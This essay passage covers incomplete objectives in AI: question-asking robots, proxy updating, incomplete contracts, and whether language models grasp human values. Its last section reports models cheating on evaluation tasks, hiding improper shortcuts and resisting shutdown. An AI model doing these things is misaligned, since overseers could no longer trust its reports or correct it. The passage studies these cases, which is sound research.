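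The program also has to ask a minimum number of questions. If nine yes-or-no matters are open and either answer to each is equally likely, the traveller could want any of 512 combinations. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number, so the program needs at least nine answers to be sure of the right combination. It can need fewer on average if it knows what travellers usually want. If each matter has the usual answer nine times in ten, independently of the others, the uncertainty is only about 4.2 bits. Questions such as "Is everything as usual?" could then bring the average well below nine, although a traveller with unusual wishes would still have to answer more.

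These counts assume that the program has been told which nine features are open. The traveller's request left 17 features unmentioned. If the program were told only that she cared about nine of them, there would be 24,310 possible sets of nine and 512 ways to fill in each set, so it would need at least 24 answers.

### Questions aimed at the gaps

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a way for a robot to find out which features have been left open before it asks questions. They start from the premise that people who teach a robot by demonstration cannot attend to everything at once. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person.

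The method has four steps:

1. The robot looks for features that vary in ways suggesting the teacher did not control them. A language model helps it to discard features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it thought it had learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
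3. It shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, the movements tend to differ in those.
4. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

The second step matters because careless demonstrations can mislead the robot. If it treats every demonstration as deliberate, it may conclude that its teacher wants the coffee close to people, and then have to use its early questions to correct this mistake.

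In simulations with two kitchen-like scenes, the robot's choices after five questions scored 13.0% higher on average than when a standard method chose the questions. The difference was 11.3% after ten questions. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

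Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting beliefs and with and without explanations. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one was unsure how much weight to give the highlighted feature relative to the others.

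The simulations gave some support to that worry. When only one feature had been neglected, the robot with explanations improved quickly and then got worse. Its questions focused on the neglected feature, so the answers did not help it balance that feature against the rest.

The user study was easier than real use. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could find them. They also told participants which four objectives to pursue and showed them examples of good behaviour. The results therefore measure how well people could convey a known goal, which is easier than working out what they want. In the simulations, the robot sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded useful information, although further questions could recover it.

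Answering questions was physically much easier than guiding a robot's arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had given corrective demonstrations in an earlier study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

The robot still starts with a list of candidate features that somebody supplies, generates or learns. It can ask questions to find out how much the distance to a person matters, but only because that distance was already on the list.

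### Changing the proxy as the world changes

People can also correct an objective after the system starts work. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version of their model, a person checks the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. They prove that a series of short-run proxies can keep improving true utility if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If each proxy can include k features, the improvement continues until the k + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive.

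Combining these updates with a ban on changing omitted features gives a stronger result. At each step, the proxy includes the features where extra resources would add the most and the least utility. The robot trades one off against the other and leaves all other features unchanged. Under the paper's assumptions, the world then approaches the best feasible state.

Suppose we extend Neth's example to three features. The feasible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 24$, no feature can fall below zero, and true utility is $x + y + z$. The proxy can include only two features at a time.

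| Round | Features in the proxy | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | $x$ and $y$ | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 8.64 |
| 2 | $x$ and $z$ | 2.81 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 8.94 |
| 3 | $x$ and $y$ | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 8.98 |

The best feasible state has all three features at 3, for a total of 9. If the proxy had stayed at $x + y$ and the robot had been free to lower $z$, the robot would have driven $z$ to zero and ended with a total of about 7.05, lower than at the start.

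Neth objects that this procedure assumes away the reason for using a proxy. Over the three rounds, the person must measure all three features, even though each proxy includes only two. Like the NeurIPS reviewer of the short-run theorem, he adds that finding the sensitivities requires knowing true utility. The robot must also keep the third feature constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure it.

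The objection counts more against the guarantee than against the practice of changing a proxy over time, which Neth himself accepts can sometimes prevent harm. A person who can't measure well-being precisely may still notice that it has become the most neglected feature, and adding a rough measure of it could help. Neth also mentions using several proxies at once and requiring good results on all of them, but the proxies may all leave out the same feature.

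### What courts and customs add to a contract

Contracts are incomplete for many of the same reasons as objectives are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention drafting mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of anticipating and writing down every possibility. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield ask why incomplete contracts still work fairly well.

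One of their examples is a worker whose job is to carry boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object, that other people would disapprove, and that a court might read a duty of reasonable care into the contract. Customs and courts supply terms that neither side wrote down. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no such terms to follow, so it might knock the vase over.

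Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps as people do, by working out which terms their community would treat as implied. For the booking program, "a door that locks" would be implied because almost anyone who rents out a room would understand it, but "no red walls" would not, because that is the traveller's personal preference.

This approach works best where customs are clear and stable, but customs differ between communities and offer little guidance in new situations. Courts usually act after the harm is done, and they influence behavior partly because people want to avoid damages and disgrace. A machine that predicts what a court would decide has no reason to comply unless its designers give it one.

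### Do language models already know what people want?

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the user's criteria for judging outcomes. The user could then say "do what I should wish for", or say nothing. When Yudkowsky wrote this in 2007, no machine came close to recognising those criteria. Language models now learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can answer many everyday moral questions sensibly.

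In 2023, GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to follow instructions and keep within moral limits fairly well. Matthew Barnett argued that year, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this should change people's minds about part of the older case for worrying about AI. He did not claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected AI systems to misunderstand human values.

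Barnett's argument concerns what he calls the value identification problem, which is to produce a usable function that gives the value of any outcome. A machine that understands people is not enough, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing the function, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as an average person's. The older writers had expected such a function to be hard to produce because human values are complex.

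Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of values matters because it affects what people would have to make a superintelligence want. He thinks a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but nobody knows how to make a system pursue what the evaluator approves of. Barnett answered that motivating a machine is a separate problem. He claims only that specifying the goal now looks easier than the essay made it seem.

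If the traveller asks a language model what her request leaves out, the answer will probably include the date, noise and the lock. This makes listing features much easier than it looked in 2007, but a program searching for low prices still might not use the list.

An evaluator model that judges outcomes about as well as an average person is still a proxy, and its mistakes matter more as another system searches harder for highly rated outcomes. The reward models in the overoptimization experiments were useful at first but became misleading as optimization continued. Barnett's case is therefore stronger for everyday assistance than for a system powerful enough to find the rare outcomes its evaluator misjudges.

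Later evidence partly supports both sides. The models in Yang and colleagues' 2025 experiments met many requirements that the prompts left out, which they could not have done without some information about what people commonly want. But they often missed requirements that apply only in certain circumstances.

Other results suggest that AI systems sometimes recognise a requirement but don't act on it. In 2026, some of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested found a problem but never fixed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. Neth cites studies from 2025 in which language models took improper shortcuts and hid them, or resisted shutdown, though he notes that some of the resistance may have been role-play.

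These cases fit Yudkowsky's distinction, but they don't show whether motivation was the cause. An agent that finds a fault and never repairs it may have lost track of it in a long task. A more direct test would be to ask a model whether a shortcut is acceptable, then give it a task where taking that shortcut would raise its score. If the model rejected the shortcut when asked but took it during the task, a lack of understanding would be a poor explanation.
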